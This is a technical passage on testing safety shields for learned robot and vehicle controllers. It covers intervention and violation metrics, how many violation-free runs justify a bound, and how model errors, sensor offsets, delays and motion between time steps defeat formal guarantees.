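| Intervention rate | Share of decisions in which the shield changed the action |
| Fallback rate | Share of decisions that used the fallback, and the reason |
| Size of corrections | Typical and largest distance between the proposed and executed actions |
| Rate of change | Largest jump between consecutive executed actions |
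| Computing time | High percentiles, the slowest case, and the share of missed deadlines |
| Task success | Results for all three versions |

The designer has to define what counts as a violation before the test. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often settle for legal or passive safety, which doesn't count accidents that other people make unavoidable as violations. A test report should list these accidents separately, because a person who walks into a stopped robot can still get hurt.

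An intervention rate doesn't show whether the interventions were necessary. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes separate rates for unsafe and safe actions. Suppose a simulator with perfect information labels 500 of 10,000 proposed actions as unsafe. The shield intervenes in 495 of these and in 190 of the 9,500 safe ones, so it catches 99% of unsafe actions and needlessly changes 2% of safe ones. If 5 of the 495 interventions come after the machine has already committed to the action, the shield catches only 98% of unsafe actions in time. The paper's printed formulas don't count a switch to a fallback as an intervention, so a shield that always switched to braking in time would score zero. A designer who uses the formulas should count these switches too.

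With continuous actions, an intervention can also be too small. If a faulty shield changes the braking car's proposed acceleration from +1 to −0.5 m/s², the car still has 0.44 m less than it needs to stop. Or's residual violation score averages such shortfalls over all decisions. One 0.44 m shortfall in 10,000 decisions adds less than 0.1 mm to the average, so the report should also include the largest shortfall.

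For computing time, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend measuring the whole delay from sensor to actuator under a realistic load, because rare delays can cause most of the risk. A shield that makes ten decisions per second and misses 0.1% of its deadlines makes a late decision every 100 seconds on average, even if its mean computing time is short.

Slow computation can also reduce task success. Gao and colleagues cite a test of the robot model OpenVLA in which the standard version succeeded in 71.3% of real-robot trials and an 8-bit version in 58.1%. OpenVLA's developers attributed the drop to slower inference, and a 4-bit version did as well as the standard one. A shield also adds computation, so the final test should run on the computer that will control the machine.

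### How many runs are enough

A test without violations does not show that the violation rate is zero. If each run has a probability p of containing a violation, the probability of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate per run |
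|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

Krasowski and colleagues tested each configuration in 30 episodes after training. Those episodes alone don't rule out a violation rate of almost 10%, so confidence in the shields has to come mainly from the proof.

Even after 3,000 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%, or one violation per day on a machine that does 1,000 runs a day. If one of the 3,000 runs contains a violation, the bound rises to about 0.16%. If the developers then change the shield, they have to start counting again.

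The runs must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive time steps from one run do not count as 3,000 independent runs, and neither do 3,000 runs from the same starting state in a simulator without randomness.

The bound covers only the conditions in the test. If one in 1,000 random starts leads to an emergency, 3,000 runs will contain about three emergencies. The designer should therefore add a second set of runs that start near the edge of the safe set, with the weakest brakes, largest sensor errors and longest delays that the proof allows. Any violation in these runs points to a mistake in the proof, the software or the test. A third set can go beyond the proof's assumptions to measure how quickly the shield gets worse.

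Comparing task success also takes many runs. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 independent runs per version. Matched runs, in which both versions start from the same state, can reduce this number. Suppose that in 500 matched pairs, the unshielded policy alone succeeds in 30 and the shielded policy alone succeeds in 12. If the shield had no effect on success, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The other 458 pairs, in which both versions succeed or both fail, don't affect this calculation.

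### How a guarantee fails in practice

A machine can crash even if its shield's safety proof is correct, because the proof covers a model of the machine. Logs can reveal differences between the model and the machine, often before an accident. For each decision, they should contain the estimated state, the proposed and executed actions, the predicted next states, and the times of measurement and execution.

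#### Wrong model

Suppose the braking car's controller commands −5 m/s² but worn brakes deliver only −4 m/s². After each half-second of braking, the car is 0.5 m/s faster than predicted. The earlier reachable-set check allows for a speed error of at most 0.2 m/s, so the measured speed falls outside the predicted range. If sensor error cannot explain the difference, even one such measurement shows that the model does not cover the real machine. Engineers should look for these cases even when every run has ended safely.

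#### Wrong state estimate

If a sensor reports that the wall is 14 m away when it is only 13.5 m away, the shield permits braking as gently as 0.91 m/s², although the safe minimum is about 1.38 m/s². A car that brakes this gently hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s, even if it brakes fully from the next step on, and the logged distance to the wall at impact is still half a metre.

This error is hard to find because the predictions and the measurements contain the same half-metre offset and therefore still match. This is what Or calls a silent failure, because the system keeps running and looks normal while it acts on false information about the world. A second, independent sensor can reveal the offset. The shield can also be restricted to actions that are safe for every state within the sensor's error range, but this works only if the range is correct. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require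 verification of the perception system as well.

#### Delay

If commands take effect 0.1 s late, a car moving at 10 m/s travels another metre before it begins to brake. If the shield leaves no margin for this delay, the car hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. In the logs, the measured acceleration follows each new command with the same delay. The delay causes prediction errors mainly just after a command changes, whereas weak brakes cause errors for as long as the car brakes.

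Robot policies that produce several actions at a time can send commands frequently while relying on old observations. Gao and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions and then executes one every 20 milliseconds. The robot receives 50 commands per second, but the observation behind each chunk is 100 milliseconds old at the first command and 20 milliseconds older at each one after that. A shield should check each command against a fresh measurement instead of approving the whole chunk once, unless its proof covers everything that could happen during the chunk.

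#### Motion between time steps

A drone that flies at 10 m/s and makes a decision every half second moves 5 m between decisions. It can cross a no-fly zone 1 m thick without being inside it at either decision, and a log of only those two positions would not show the violation. To find it, engineers have to record positions more often or reconstruct the path between them. To prevent it, the check has to cover every position the drone could occupy during the step. The benchmark was not designed to reveal this problem, because Krasowski and colleagues simulated both machines in discrete time steps.

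### Blocking a command does not stop a machine

Reviews of robot safety from 2026 call for checks on much more than motion. Or lists seven questions to ask about each proposed action:

- Does it fit the instruction and the rules against misuse?
- Is the estimate of the current state reliable enough?
- Can the machine physically perform it?
- Do the rules of the place and the task allow it?
- Will it remain safe over the relevant future?
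- What should happen if the answer is no?
- Can engineers reconstruct the decision later?

In his example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s towards a pallet. With a reaction delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m.

An obstruction leaves only 0.8 m of reliably free space, so the robot should not continue. A filter that checks only the instruction would allow the instruction to drive to a pallet, and a motor controller might accept the command if it used an outdated map.

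In the review, Or argues for a separate layer that combines all these checks. He heads the company STATE16 and wrote the review under its name, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. The review's stated contributions are definitions, a taxonomy and metrics, not experiments.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) works at a higher level. It combines rules for which capabilities a robot may use with monitoring during the task, rollback and an audit record. Such rules can keep a robot out of a room, but they do not determine its motor torques.

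*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of which serious hazards a robot still relies on its learned policy to protect against. Barriers that work without the policy include a certified emergency stop, a mechanical limit, a separately enforced speed or force limit, and an independently evaluated safety filter. The decision to release a robot should be based on a documented safety case for the complete configuration.

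Many of these checks only accept or reject a command, which is not enough to control a moving machine. If a gate blocks a proposed +1 m/s² for the braking car and sends nothing in its place, the car coasts into the wall. A drone that receives no thrust command may fall. Each rejected command must therefore be replaced with a verified one.

A gate that always responds with full braking is safe but as abrupt as model predictive shielding. Or's scheme also allows smaller corrections because it can modify an action. He describes projection as one way to do this when the limits are explicit.

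A designer can therefore keep yes-or-no checks for questions such as whether an operator has permission to start a task, and use the shield to enforce numerical limits. A speed limit of 1 m/s in a warehouse aisle, for example, can become another constraint on the robot's acceleration. The designer has to repeat the realizability proof with that constraint, since a robot that enters the aisle at 2 m/s cannot obey the limit immediately.
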